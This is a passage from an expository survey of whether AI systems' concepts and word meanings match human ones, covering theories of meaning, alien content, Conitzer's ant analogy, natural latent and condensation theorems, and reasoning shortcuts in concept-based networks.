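The other theory comes from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who explained a linguistic form's meaning by the function it has historically served. People keep reusing a form because it does something useful for both speaker and hearer. Statements, for instance, survive because they often give hearers true beliefs. Each new statement has this function even if it fails, just as a stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood. The ant's trail has no such function because its resemblance to a sentence is a coincidence. Grindrod suggests that a language model's outputs do have one, because training makes the model sensitive to the reasons people reused each word.

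On either theory, a model can use "high risk" very oddly and still say, in ordinary English, that Lucie is high risk. If she is not, the statement is false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss a similar human case, adapted from Mandelkern and Linzen, in which a student who knows nothing else about Peano reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats the claim, she still refers to Peano and says something false about him, because Gödel proved it. In such cases, the divergence is between the word's public meaning and the pattern that governs the model's use of it. Training records are evidence of the public meaning, but an examiner has to compare the model's uses with people's to find the pattern. This theory best supports the idea that English output has English meaning, but that meaning gives little assurance that the model uses the words as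 people do.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that borrowing a word also takes an intention. As Kripke pointed out, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not using it to refer to the emperor. Grindrod accepts that words such as "that", whose reference depends on the occasion, remain a problem. Explanations of their reference that don't rely on intentions often appeal to pointing or tone of voice, which a text model lacks.

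They also imagine a community whose language, English*, looks exactly like English but has very different meanings. A model trained on its texts would plausibly have the same weights and outputs as one trained on English, so they conclude that models are not sensitive to meaning. For the texts to match, however, the meanings would have to differ as thoroughly as in Putnam's permutations. If the only difference were that the community used "cat" for cherries, it would write about cats growing on trees, and the model would learn different patterns. A defender of the public-language theory can also accept the example and say that each model's words mean what they mean in the community whose texts it learned from. In that case, nobody could tell what a model's words mean from its weights alone.

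Public meanings can change too. *Technohybridism* (2026) asks how a community's use of words changes once its members start reading text written by models. If enough people adopted a model's odd use of "high risk", the divergence would disappear even though the model had not changed.

### Relations to the world

Cappelen and Dever argue that what an AI system represents depends on its relations to its surroundings and to the people who make and use it, a view philosophers call externalism. They think that looking for meaning in a network's weights is like examining a banknote's fibres to find out why it is valuable, when its value depends on how people use it.

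Cappelen and Dever start from Kripke's theory of names, in which parents name a baby and the name then passes from speaker to speaker. A later speaker can refer to the physicist Richard Feynman without being able to say who he was. The credit-scoring system SmartCredit was never present at a naming, so Cappelen and Dever propose keeping the general pattern of such theories and dropping the details that are peculiar to people. One resulting principle is that a system can refer to the main causal source of a body of information in its training data. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer is the main source of what a model has learned about the name, then on this principle the model would refer to the boxer even when giving another Muhammad his credit score.

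There are many ways to adapt a theory, and Cappelen and Dever recommend choosing whichever gives the interpreters the most knowledge. They take the idea from Timothy Williamson, who imagines a man who believes he can read character from faces. The man looks at a woman, Bea, and says "she" has several traits that Bea lacks but that a stranger in New Zealand happens to have. Taking "she" to mean the stranger would make most of his beliefs true, but it would not make them knowledge. He does know by sight that Bea is in front of him, which is why Williamson thinks "she" refers to Bea.

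SmartCredit is an example of how a divergence could arise on this view. It learned from assessors' scores, not from records of who repaid. Its "high risk" might therefore refer to actual risk, which the assessors were trying to judge, or only to what an assessor would have said. The two would differ if assessors had been unfair to self-employed people. An auditor could find out how the assessors worked and how the bank uses the output, and then compare the scores of self-employed applicants with their later repayments. If these did not match, SmartCredit might be wrong about risk or right about assessors' opinions. Under the rule about knowledge, the second description seems better, because it makes the outputs more reliable. An auditor who accepted it would have to warn the bank that "high risk" does not mean what its staff think.

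### Shared conceptual structure

In their 2024 position paper, Rane and colleagues argue that mutual understanding requires a shared conceptual structure as well as a shared language. In their example, followers of Aristotle's physics and of Newton's both talk about "motion", but the first use the word to explain changes in a thing's qualities and the second to explain the paths of projectiles. They argue that people must likewise align an AI system's concepts with their own before they can align its values. They also mention a self-driving Uber car that killed a jaywalking pedestrian. They attribute the death to the car having no concept of crossing a street away from a crosswalk, so an instruction to protect pedestrians would not have helped.

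On this view, a system's concept diverges from a person's if it connects differently to other concepts and to experience. To test a system's concept of an apple, Rane and colleagues would use studies of child development to establish what people can reasonably expect each other to know about apples. This might include recognising them by sight and knowing what it is like to hold or bite one. They also want tests to include conversation, since one person may think of red apples and another of green ones, but they can sort this out as they talk. They are more cautious about training chatbots on people's ratings, because ratings reward good behaviour and it is unclear whether they lead a system to form human-like concepts.

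A related theory does not require experience for meaning. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes Piantadosi and Hill's proposal that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. Nobody perceives a prime number or a quark directly, and text contains many of the relations that give such words their meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that relations alone do not determine meaning. For example, the rule for "and" makes a compound statement true only if both its parts are true. An electrical circuit can follow the same rule, with high voltage in place of truth, without its voltages expressing any statement.

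The same difficulty affects comparisons of internal states. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that two models can arrange their representations similarly while responding to different properties of the input. SmartCredit and a human assessor might group applicants similarly even though SmartCredit relies on postcodes and the assessor on late payments. Rane and colleagues also want to test links to perception and action, which would rule out some of these cases.

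### Content that people cannot express

People can describe every alternative meaning of "high risk" given so far. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) consider machines with alien content, which human beings do not or cannot express.

In their first example, people in a community are dying younger and nobody knows why. Researchers give a data-mining system medical records, weather patterns, crime reports, traffic data and much else. The system identifies a crucial factor and points to some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor could be a known disease or one that nobody has named yet. But it could cut across categories such as "disease" and "violence", so that people would not know what kind of thing to look for. They would at least know that the system was sorting things into a class, and might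 learn the class from examples.

Their second example removes that help. A map-making system is free to redesign its own methods. It adopts unfamiliar projections and geometries, merges spatial, temporal and political relations, and uses symbols that mean something only in combination. Eventually people might not recognise its products as maps.

Both examples are imaginary and show at most that alien content is possible. In their earlier book, Cappelen and Dever warned against concluding that a network has alien contents merely because its calculations are hard to understand.

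Cappelen and Dever see two obstacles to translating such a machine, even for a linguist who had managed to translate "gavagai". The linguist might recognise that the machine was classifying things but find no human category that matched its classification. Radical translation also works by crediting speakers with beliefs, desires or rational actions, and a machine might have none of these.

Cappelen and Dever suggest two remedies. The first is bridging, in which people look for human content that is close enough to the machine's. The human content may resemble the machine's or overlap with it, as a verbal description captures part of what a painting shows. Where neither is possible, people can look for content that plays a similar role. "Ouch" expresses pain without stating anything, but someone who understands it as "I am in pain" will respond sensibly. This kind of bridging requires knowing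 what role the content plays for the machine, which people may get wrong.

The second remedy, integration, is to start using the machine's concept. Suppose people introduce the word "gloobish" for whatever makes a machine's red light flash. If "gloobish" just means "has the feature that makes the light flash", people can define the word without learning what the feature is. Cappelen and Dever want "gloobish" to mean the feature itself, with the machine used only to pick out that feature. They are unsure how to achieve this. People borrow words from experts partly out of respect for what the experts know, and it may make no sense to respect a machine for what it knows. If the machine's words get their meaning from causal relations, people might be able to adopt them just by spending time with the machine. If the words depend on conventions of trust and truthfulness, people may be unable to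 take part in those conventions. Experiments that teach people a machine's concepts test whether people can apply them, but not which of these theories is right.

### How different a machine's language could be

Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, distinguishes three degrees of strangeness in these examples. The mildest is a grue-like predicate. Suppose "high risk" meant having late payments for people who applied before 2020, and owning a dog for people who applied later. The concept would be bizarre, but still true of some people and false of others. Eklund doesn't regard a language as alien just because it has words like this.

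A language would be alien in a deeper way if its sentences could be true or false but were not made of names, predicates or other familiar kinds of expression. Eklund discusses a language invented by Agustín Rayo in which every symbol belongs to the same category and a string of symbols picks out a set of possible worlds, much as coordinates pick out a place. In such a language, "Lucie is high risk" could be true exactly when Lucie is high risk, even though no part of the sentence referred to Lucie.

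The most radical possibility is that an AI system's sentences have no truth conditions. Cappelen and Dever suggest that a language model's outputs might instead express constraints on probabilities. If "Lucie is high risk" meant only "raise the probability that Lucie will default", nothing that happened later would make it false, even if she repaid the loan in full.

Different tests would suit these cases. Trying the system on new applicants could expose the dog-owner rule. An examiner could look for familiar sentence structure by replacing "Lucie" with other names and checking whether each name makes the same contribution in every sentence. But coordinates also combine in regular ways, so a system that passed might still be using Rayo's language. Testing for truth conditions would be harder, because a system that says "that was false" when Lucie repays might be using "false" in an unfamiliar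 way too.

A language that looks strange may have an ordinary structure. "Socrates Plato" is not an English sentence, but people could easily agree to use it to mean that Socrates is Plato. Eklund also considers whether text that looks familiar could have an alien structure. This idea depends on a disputed theory that people learn language using innate structures specific to language, while neural networks use general learning methods. Eklund calls the idea speculative and allows that a model's English sentences may well have their ordinary meaning. There is less reason to expect human structure in a language that AI systems develop for themselves.

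Philosophers who allow that machines might get their meanings in unfamiliar ways need some limit on which ways count. Cappelen and Dever imagine someone who insists that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing, because the position of quartz crystals determines meaning in rocks. To exclude such claims, they ask why a given mechanism should determine meaning at all, which is a question of meta-metasemantics. They suggest that a chain of past uses determines what a name refers to because people use names to pass on information about distant things. If this kind of explanation also differs between machines and people, one can ask for a further explanation, and Cappelen and Dever accept that the questions may continue without end.

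Eklund objects that this makes the meaning of every word depend on an endless series of facts, each determined by the next. He proposes one general theory of what gives any expression in any language its meaning, with theories of particular languages as special cases. A general law does not cause its instances, so no endless series arises. Cappelen and Dever's rule about knowledge could belong to this general theory and would not need a separate level. Eklund's proposal is simpler and would suit an examiner better, because the questions would end at the general theory, but philosophers have not yet agreed on one.

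### When human concepts run out

Cappelen and Dever argue that alien content matters for safety because a machine can follow a rule against injuring people only if it has the concept of injury or something close to it. They suggest checking whether facts about human flourishing determine the meaning of the machine's nearest concept. Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that a far more capable system might have options that human concepts do not cover, so people could not give it sensible instructions even if it understood people perfectly.

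Nobody can give an example of an option that people cannot conceive, so Conitzer imagines people who serve ants and follow the ants' concepts. In one story, the people only do jobs that ants understand, such as building bridges and killing anteaters. They never study disease, and they carry on working while colonies die. In another, people who get satisfaction from killing anteaters farm them to have more to kill. A third group may use science but may take only actions that ants would recognise. They can lead an ant with a fungal infection away from its colony but may not develop an antifungal drug. In the last story, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood relativity. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, since ants that understood relativity would be very different creatures.

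A check for conceptual divergence might find nothing wrong with the anteater farms, because people and ants could agree about which animals are anteaters and which of them are dead. The ants' instructions fail because the ants never thought of farms. The council's problem is more like Carnap's question about the creature halfway between man and dog, on which Karl had no settled view. If ants have no preference about relativity, the check has nothing to compare the council's answer with.

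The analogy assumes that a machine would be as far beyond people as people are beyond ants. Conitzer recognises that much alignment research may concern more modest systems, such as ones that surpass people only in speed or engineering. Unlike ants, people can also learn new concepts from one another. Conitzer suspects that this ability has a limit, because after a century people still lack a good intuitive understanding of quantum physics. But physicists still make accurate predictions with quantum theory. People might likewise be able to judge a plan they could not fully grasp, if someone could explain how it would affect the things they care about.

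## Theorems on when concepts can be translated between minds

Cappelen and Dever hoped that people could find human content close to a machine's, but they had no test for when such content exists. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove that a certain condition guarantees that one agent can recover its concept from another's. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe but explain those observations with different latent variables. Alice wants to know when her latent must be a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses. If it is, anyone who knows the value of his latent and the right translation rule can work out the value of hers.

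In these theorems, a concept is a variable, and two concepts are equivalent if each is a function of the other. By this standard, "there is a rabbit" and "there is an undetached rabbit part" are one concept, because they are always true together. The theorems therefore do not resolve Quine's indeterminacy of reference. They address whether one mind's concept contains the information in another's, which is often what matters in practice. For example, a driver needs to know that someone is on the road, however that person is described.

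### Entropy, mediation and redundancy

Suppose two cameras photograph the same ball, which is red or blue with equal probability. Each photograph also has a speck of dust on it with probability one half, independently of the ball and the other camera. The first photograph, *X*₁, consists of a colour bit and a speck bit. The second, *X*₂, consists of the same colour bit and its own speck bit.

The entropy of a variable *Y* measures uncertainty about it in bits:

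*H*(*Y*) = −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*)

where the sum runs over the possible values of *Y*. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a variable with only one possible value has none. Each photograph has an entropy of two bits, but the two together have only three, because they share the colour. The conditional entropy *H*(*Y*|*X*) is the average uncertainty about *Y* that remains once *X* is known. Here *H*(*X*₂|*X*₁) is one bit, since someone who has seen the first photograph knows the colour in the second but not whether it has a speck. Seeing the first photograph thus removes one bit of uncertainty about the second. This reduction is their mutual information, *I*(*X*₁;*X*₂).

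Wentworth and Lorell call a latent Λ natural if it both mediates between the observations and is redundant. A latent mediates if the observations are independent given its value, so that *I*(*X*₁;*X*₂|Λ) = 0. The ball's colour does this, because someone who knows the colour learns nothing about one photograph from the other. A latent is redundant if each observation alone determines it, so that *H*(Λ|*X*₁) and *H*(Λ|*X*₂) are both zero. Colour is also redundant, since either photograph shows it.

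The table gives the errors, in bits, for several latents that someone might use to explain the photographs.

| Latent | Information the photographs still share | Left unknown by photograph 1 | Left unknown by photograph 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the ball | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The whole of photograph 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both photographs | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Speck on photograph 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A constant | 1 | 0 | 0 |

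If Alice uses the colour and Bob uses the whole of photograph 1, anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent can work out Alice's. Knowing the colour still leaves one bit of Bob's latent unknown, which is whether the photograph has a speck. Translation therefore works in one direction only, even though Bob's predictions are as good as Alice's.

### Why natural latents translate

The central theorem is that a mediator determines anything redundant. Let Λ be a mediator, which means that the two photographs are independent given the value of Λ. Let *R* be redundant, which means that one rule computes *R* from the first photograph and another computes it from the second. For any fixed value of Λ, the photographs are independent, so the results of the two rules are independent too. But both results are always *R*, so *R* must be independent of itself. This is possible only if *R* has a single possible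 value, because otherwise one result would give information about the other. Each value of Λ therefore allows only one value of *R*, which makes *R* a function of Λ.

This guarantees that Bob's latent determines Alice's if hers is natural, because a natural latent is redundant and Bob's mediates by assumption. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, and they differ only in how the two agents label the values.

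No weaker condition guarantees translation. Bob might use the whole of photograph 1 or the whole of photograph 2 as his latent, since each trivially mediates between the two. A latent that Alice can recover from anything Bob might choose must therefore be a function of each photograph separately, which is the definition of redundancy. The argument assumes that Alice's latent also mediates. Otherwise a constant would qualify, because a constant can be recovered from anything. A concept that isn't natural may still translate into a particular rival's terms, but Alice can't be sure of that before she knows which latent the rival uses.

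### Turning the conditions into a check

Real variables rarely meet either condition exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version with errors:

*H*(*R*|Λ) ≤ *I*(*X*₁;*X*₂|Λ) + *H*(*R*|*X*₁) + *H*(*R*|*X*₂)

The left side is how much of *R* remains unknown to someone who knows Λ. To check for conceptual divergence, let *R* be a human concept and Λ a variable inside a machine. An examiner measures how well each observation reveals *R* and how much the observations still have in common once Λ is known. The sum is an upper limit on how much of the human concept Λ can leave out, and the examiner does not have to interpret Λ first.

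Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a biased coin. Carol considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and takes the median of the results, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates with no error. Given the second batch, the average remaining uncertainty about the first batch's median is 0.058 bits, mainly from coins whose bias is close to one half. Using 0.058 for both redundancy errors, Wentworth and Lorell conclude that the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of the median unknown. The first batch determines its own median exactly, so one of those errors is zero and the bound tightens to 0.058 bits.

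These errors are averages, so an error can be small even when a system fails completely on something rare. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* defines "approximately determined" as low conditional entropy, which is also an average. Suppose a pedestrian is visible in one video frame in a hundred. The entropy of whether a frame shows a pedestrian is then 0.08 bits, so a system with no information about pedestrians would still satisfy a bound of 0.12 bits. An examiner should compare the error with the entropy of the concept, and measure it separately on the frames that matter most.

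A low error is also informative only if it is lower than the error of a trivial latent. *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* shows that for any observations *X* and *Y* there is a latent with no error larger than the smallest of *I*(*X*;*Y*), *H*(*X*|*Y*) and *H*(*Y*|*X*). A copy of one observation mediates perfectly, and its only error is the uncertainty that remains about that observation once the other is known. A constant is perfectly redundant, and its only error is the mutual information. For the two photographs all three quantities are one bit, so a latent with no error improves on these trivial latents by one bit. Harwood's collaborator Jeremy Gillen also searched numerically for the best latents for a family of distributions ranging from perfectly correlated to independent. The best deterministic latents were close to the trivial ones throughout, copying an observation when the correlation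 was strong and using a constant when it was weak. Two observations can apparently be related without sharing a useful concept.

### Causes that leave imperfect traces

Redundancy is a strict condition, because many causes cannot be determined exactly from any one observation. A looser version requires only that, given one observation, the other adds no information about the latent. Researchers call a latent "stochastic" if it meets this looser condition and "deterministic" if either observation alone determines it. A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a post from August 2025, gave the example of a room whose temperature affects whether the mirror fogs and whether you have goose pimples. If both change at about the same threshold, then once you have seen one sign, the other adds nothing about the temperature, though you still can't determine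 it exactly. The temperature is then a stochastic natural latent, and whether it is above or below the threshold is a deterministic one.

That post announced a proof that whenever a good stochastic latent exists, a comparably good deterministic one does too, but Gillen and Harwood found a fatal flaw in it. A year later, Lorell (2026) published a new proof in *Redux*, written with help from language models and verified by the proof checker Lean. It shows that for two observations with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has total error at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. Other contributors soon reduced the factor to 96. Numerical searches suggest that the smallest possible factor is about 2, and one contributor proved that it is at least 1.948.

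The size of the factor matters for the check. With a factor of 96, a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.02 bits guarantees only that a deterministic one exists with an error below 1.92 bits, which is useless for a yes-or-no concept. With a factor of 2, the bound would be 0.04 bits. The looser condition isn't always easy to meet either. Wentworth and Lorell expect the bias of a die to be an approximate natural latent over two batches of 500 rolls. For a coin, a second long batch adds about half a bit to what the first revealed about the bias, however long the batches are, so the error is small only relative to everything the first batch revealed.

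### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable that all the observations share. Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) covers whole systems of concepts, some relevant to many observations and some to only one. Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains the theory with the example of an information desk. Visitors ask one or more questions at a time, and a clerk looks up the answers in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. The clerk has to fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. The aim is to minimize the amount of text fetched, without counting storage or the clerk's thinking.

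The clerk carries less when shared information has a notebook of its own. Fluid mechanics and population dynamics, for example, both use differential equations. If each subject's notebook explained them separately, the clerk would carry the same mathematics twice for a visitor with questions about both subjects. If everything were in one large notebook, the clerk would have to carry all of it for a visitor with a single question. Ordinary compression minimises the length of the whole record and can turn it into an unreadable block. *Condensation and relevance*, a later essay by Demski, stresses that condensation lets someone answer a typical question from a small part of the record.

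In the mathematical version, the questions are variables and the notebooks are latents. The latents tagged for a variable must together determine it. The cost of a query is the sum of the entropies of the latents fetched, each conditional on the latents with wider sets of tags. It can never be less than the joint entropy of the variables in the query. A condensation is perfect if it reaches this minimum for every possible query. For the two photographs, the costs in bits are:

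| Filing system | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible cost | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Colour tagged for both, each speck on its own | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Each photograph whole, under its own tag | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| All of photograph 1 tagged for both, second speck on its own | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The last row uses Bob's latent as the shared notebook. Whenever someone asks about the second photograph alone, the clerk must fetch an extra bit for the irrelevant speck in the first.

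Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, explain in what sense good solutions agree. If two condensations of the same variables are both perfect, then a latent in one, together with all the latents there that have wider sets of tags, determines the corresponding group of latents in the other. No latent has a wider set of tags than the colour, so two clerks with perfect filing systems must have equivalent notebooks for it.

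Lower down, the theorem permits real differences. Suppose one clerk replaces the notebook for the first photograph's speck with one that reads "yes" if the ball is red and there is a speck, or if the ball is blue and there isn't. This grue-like notebook takes one bit, like the original, and together with the colour it still determines the photograph, so the filing system remains perfect. But someone who reads it without knowing the colour learns nothing about specks. An examiner who compared the clerks' notebooks one at a time would find a conceptual divergence, and the theorem guarantees only that the divergence disappears when the examiner also reads the colour notebook.

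Gillen and Chiang also show that a natural latent can serve as the top notebook of a condensation, with at most twice the error. In the other direction, combining all the latents in a good condensation that bear on more than one of a chosen group of observations gives a weak natural latent, which those observations still approximately determine when any one of them is left out. The agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case of the one for condensations. Natural latents leave out private details such as the specks, and treat everything shared as a single variable.

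To see whether low scores identify sensible concepts, Gillen and Chiang considered 36 points on a plane that fall into four clusters, which form two groups. One model predicted each point from all the earlier ones and scored very badly on most subsets. Another generated all the points at once from a single random vector and scored well only when a query covered all the points. A model with separate latents for the groups, the clusters and their common shape came much closer to the minimum on most subsets. Its scores were still imperfect because a few points don't determine the centre of a cluster exactly.

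When scores are imperfect, information about one concept can leak into its neighbours, and the guarantees become harder to state. *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) describes a stricter condition, almost perfect condensation. If two systems both satisfy it and their concepts are well separated, meaning that no two concepts bear on nearly the same observations, the concepts should match one to one. Without that separation, a few concepts in one system determine each concept in the other. In Eisenstat's main example, there are many biased dice, each observation is the sum of rolls of two of them, and the latents that emerge are the biases. He calls the example somewhat artificial and asks for better ones.

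*Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* (2026) splits the excess in the score into two parts, which makes the score more useful for diagnosis. The first is the uncertainty about the latents that remains after seeing the observations in the query. A high value suggests that the system includes hidden detail that the data do not support. The second is any dependence among the latents that the wider latents do not explain. A high value here suggests that the system has put shared information in the wrong latents.

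### Agreed predictions and agreed observations

The translation guarantee assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions. Goodman's problem therefore cannot arise between them, because someone who projects "grue" predicts different colors for future emeralds than someone who projects "green". The driving network with merged concepts falls outside the theorem because it outputs actions and never predicts what another camera would show, so there are no predictions to compare. A network that predicted the second camera's view as well as people do would need to carry information about any pedestrian visible to both cameras, though its display might still label the pedestrian incorrectly.

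The theorems still hold with small errors in mediation and redundancy, but they can fail when two minds' predictions differ slightly. Suppose Alice thinks there is one chance in a thousand that two radio receivers will pick up the same random message, 10,000 bits long, and that otherwise both will stay silent. Bob is certain that both will stay silent. Their probabilities for any event differ by at most 0.001. For Alice, the message is a natural latent with an entropy of about ten bits. Bob needs no latent to explain silence, so he has nothing from which to recover hers. This is a serious gap when comparing people with a machine that predicts better than they do.

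Alice and Bob also have to divide the world into the same observations. In the ball example, each camera gives a colour reading and a speck reading. Grouping the readings by camera makes colour a natural latent. If the two colour readings are grouped together and the two speck readings together, the two groups are independent, so a constant mediates between them and there is no shared concept to find. Demski notes that Eisenstat avoided the word "observable" because breaking experience into variables already imposes concepts on it.

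Wentworth and Lorell picture the observations as regions separated in space or time, which people and machines could plausibly agree on. This still leaves room for judgement, because their bounds get worse as the number of observations grows. For this reason, they recommend treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500.

### When there is no natural latent

An exact natural latent exists only if some feature explains everything the observations have in common and can be determined with certainty from each observation alone. Many related observations have no such feature. For example, the heights of fathers and sons are correlated, but almost any height in a father is compatible with almost any height in his son, so there is no informative feature that can be determined from the father's height alone and also from the son's alone. Shared genes explain much of the correlation and are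 a good scientific concept, but they aren't a natural latent over these two observations because they can't be determined from one person's height.

A group of variables can also carry information that none of them carries alone. Researchers call this synergy, and readers raised it as a difficulty in the discussion of *Natural Latents: The Concepts*. For example, someone tosses two fair coins and writes on a card whether they match. Any two of the three results are independent, but together they determine the third. The only variable that each result determines by itself is a constant, and conditioning on a constant leaves the three results dependent, so there is no natural latent over them. Condensation has the same problem. If each result has its own notebook, a visitor who asks for all three has to read three bits, although the results contain only two bits of information. Any way of avoiding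 this increases the number of bits read for a smaller query. Demski reports that for some variables even an approximately perfect condensation is impossible.

Eisenstat gives the more familiar example of a picture of a tree. One latent variable might describe the tree's rough position and shape, and others might describe the details of each branch. If the tree were far larger than its branches, someone could learn its shape without looking at any particular branch, and the concepts would separate cleanly, but real trees have structure at every scale in between. For a random walk, which also lacks a preferred scale, he describes latent models that divide the path at different points, and expects each variable in one model to depend on a few variables in another. Similarly, two minds might describe a scene equally well without having matching concepts for its parts.

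The algorithmic version of condensation, which counts the length of actual strings, has a further problem with small amounts of information. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* considers a random string in which 70% of the digits are ones. Each digit carries only about 0.88 bits on average, but a notebook for it has to contain at least one whole bit. The system must either ignore the 70% pattern or group digits together, in which case looking up a single digit requires reading more bits.

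### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The theorems show that natural latents translate, but not that minds will use them. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that a wide range of minds in the same environment will arrive at approximately the same concepts. As evidence, Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn a word from a few examples, so they must have narrowed down its possible meanings before hearing it. They also note that separately trained networks appear to develop similar representations.

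Their favourite physical example is a gas in a closed box. *The Plan* (2025), their annual research update, explains that each collision between molecules amplifies any uncertainty about their motion. After a short time, the only facts that still help to predict the gas are its energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box. This is a fact about the gas, whoever is observing it, so an alien or a superintelligence would have to rely on the same quantities. Temperature is approximately a natural latent, because distant regions of the gas all reveal it and are nearly independent once it is known.

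Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect convergence more widely. A natural latent contains the least information of any mediator, so a system with limited capacity to pass information would benefit from representing it. It also contains the most information that every observation repeats, so a system that must still work when it loses any one input would benefit from tracking it. They offer these as intuitions and have not proved that training produces either tendency. The driving network, for instance, had limited capacity for concepts and gained nothing by distinguishing pedestrians from red lights.

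Temperature is also an easy case. A critic replying to *The Plan* argued that concepts such as love and humour depend on the architecture of human minds, and that a machine built differently might not find them natural. If so, this would matter a great deal, because *Why Care About Natural Latents?* presents translation as a way to specify what people value, and argues that people's values concern latent variables in their own models of the world rather than the positions of particles. Many ordinary human concepts also fail the redundancy condition. For example, two photographs of a car can each show its colour, but neither shows whether somebody stole it.

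Even where a natural latent exists, the guarantee covers only what information a mind has, not how the mind stores it. If Bob kept photograph 1 scrambled by a fixed cipher, the colour would still be a function of what he stored, but Alice might never manage to compute it. Critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis raised this issue in *Results don't discuss encoding/representation of abstractions*, and *The Plan* concedes that natural latents reveal much less about representation than about what information minds need to pass on. Wentworth and Lorell call it a wide-open question how networks represent the structure of their environment. They also leave the agents to work out which words refer to which natural latents, so a machine could have the human concept and still use the concept's name for something else.

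### Attempts to apply the theorems to language models

One assumption is easy to satisfy in a trained network. When a model reads one passage and then predicts the next, all the information it carries over from the first passage goes through its activations. The full set of activations therefore mediates between the passages, at least under the model's own predictions. But using the full set is like Bob using the whole photograph. If people and the model make the same predictions, and a human concept is natural over the two passages, the theorem implies that the concept is somewhere in the activations, but it doesn't identify a unit or direction.

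Other theorems say more about where to look, at the price of stronger assumptions. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) supposes that hidden concepts generate both a text and its next token. If a model's activation *f*(*x*) for a text *x* has *m* entries, the theorem also requires *m* + 1 tokens whose output vectors differ in *m* independent directions. Then

*f*(*x*) ≈ **A** · [log *p*(*c* = *c*ᵢ | *x*)]ᵢ + **b**

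where *c* stands for the hidden concepts, the bracket lists the log-probabilities of their possible values given the text, **A** is a fixed matrix, and **b** a fixed vector. Each entry of the activation may thus mix many concepts together. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) breaks this mixture into contributions from separate concepts, but it needs a further assumption that the text almost completely determines every concept, which is much like redundancy. Both theorems presuppose concepts that generated the text. If a person's concept of irony was not among them, neither theorem implies that the model has it.

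*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) computed condensation scores for actual networks, including GPT-2 small, an early language model. For most of the tests, Kirchner recorded an activation for each of 50,000 short stretches of text and extracted features using sparse autoencoders, principal component analysis (which finds the directions in which activations vary most) and, as a control, random directions. He turned each feature into a yes-or-no concept, tagged it with the word positions it correlated with, and compared the resulting score with the score for storing every word.

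In artificial data with seven planted concepts, the sparse autoencoder got 86% of the way to the best possible score. The score was highest when Kirchner set the threshold so that features were on 15% of the time, which matches how often each planted concept was present, although the procedure did not use that figure. On the openings of children's stories, the sparse autoencoder again did best and random directions did worst. The autoencoder's top feature responded to "once upon a time there was a".

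The ranking of the methods changed on a task in which GPT-2 had to notice that a word had appeared earlier in a list. The shared concept was which of 50 words came first, and principal component analysis scored clearly best. The sparse autoencoder used its few yes-or-no concepts for individual words, such as "the first word is gym", each of which applied to only about 2% of the lists. So the score depended on whether a method's assumptions about the form of concepts suited the data. On random passages from the web, no method did noticeably better than storing the words. Kirchner points out that the scores reflect concepts shared across word positions, and that dividing the text into phrases or clauses might give a different result.

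Kirchner acknowledges that none of this tested whether two good condensations of the same data agree. He suggests training two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points and checking whether they find the same concepts at the same positions. Agreement would support the theorem's relevance to networks, but both sets would come from a machine, so a comparison with human concepts would need evidence from people.

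## Counting the unintended concepts that fit every rule and label

Training two networks and comparing their concepts, as Kirchner suggests, samples two of the many outcomes that training could produce. When a system's rules are written down, an engineer can count all the possible outcomes. Even the driving rule, with its two concepts, allows 27 ways of reading the road. The system has to report a clear road as clear, because nothing else leads to "go", but it can report each of the three situations that call for a stop as any of the three. An engineer can use this count to check, before training a network, whether the rules and labels are enough to fix what the concepts mean.

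### Why training cannot choose the intended concepts

Marconato and colleagues put the count in general form in 2023. Let *g* stand for the true concepts behind an input, such as the digits in two handwritten images. A rule β turns concepts into a label. The network's reader, the part that extracts concepts from images, turns the true concepts *g* into its own concepts α(*g*). The map α fits the training data if

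β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every *g* that occurs in training.

The intended map leaves the concepts unchanged, so α(*g*) = *g*. Every other map that fits is a reasoning shortcut. The number of maps that satisfy the equation is the number of ways to interpret the data without producing a wrong label. The theorem assumes that each input contains enough information to recover its true concepts, and that each combination of concepts determines exactly one label.

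These networks usually learn by maximum likelihood, which means that training adjusts them to make the correct labels as probable as possible. For an input *x*, the reader gives a probability to each combination of concepts *c*. The probability of a label *y* is the sum over all the combinations that lead to it:

*p*(*y*|*x*) = Σ *p*(*c*|*x*), over every *c* with β(*c*) = *y*

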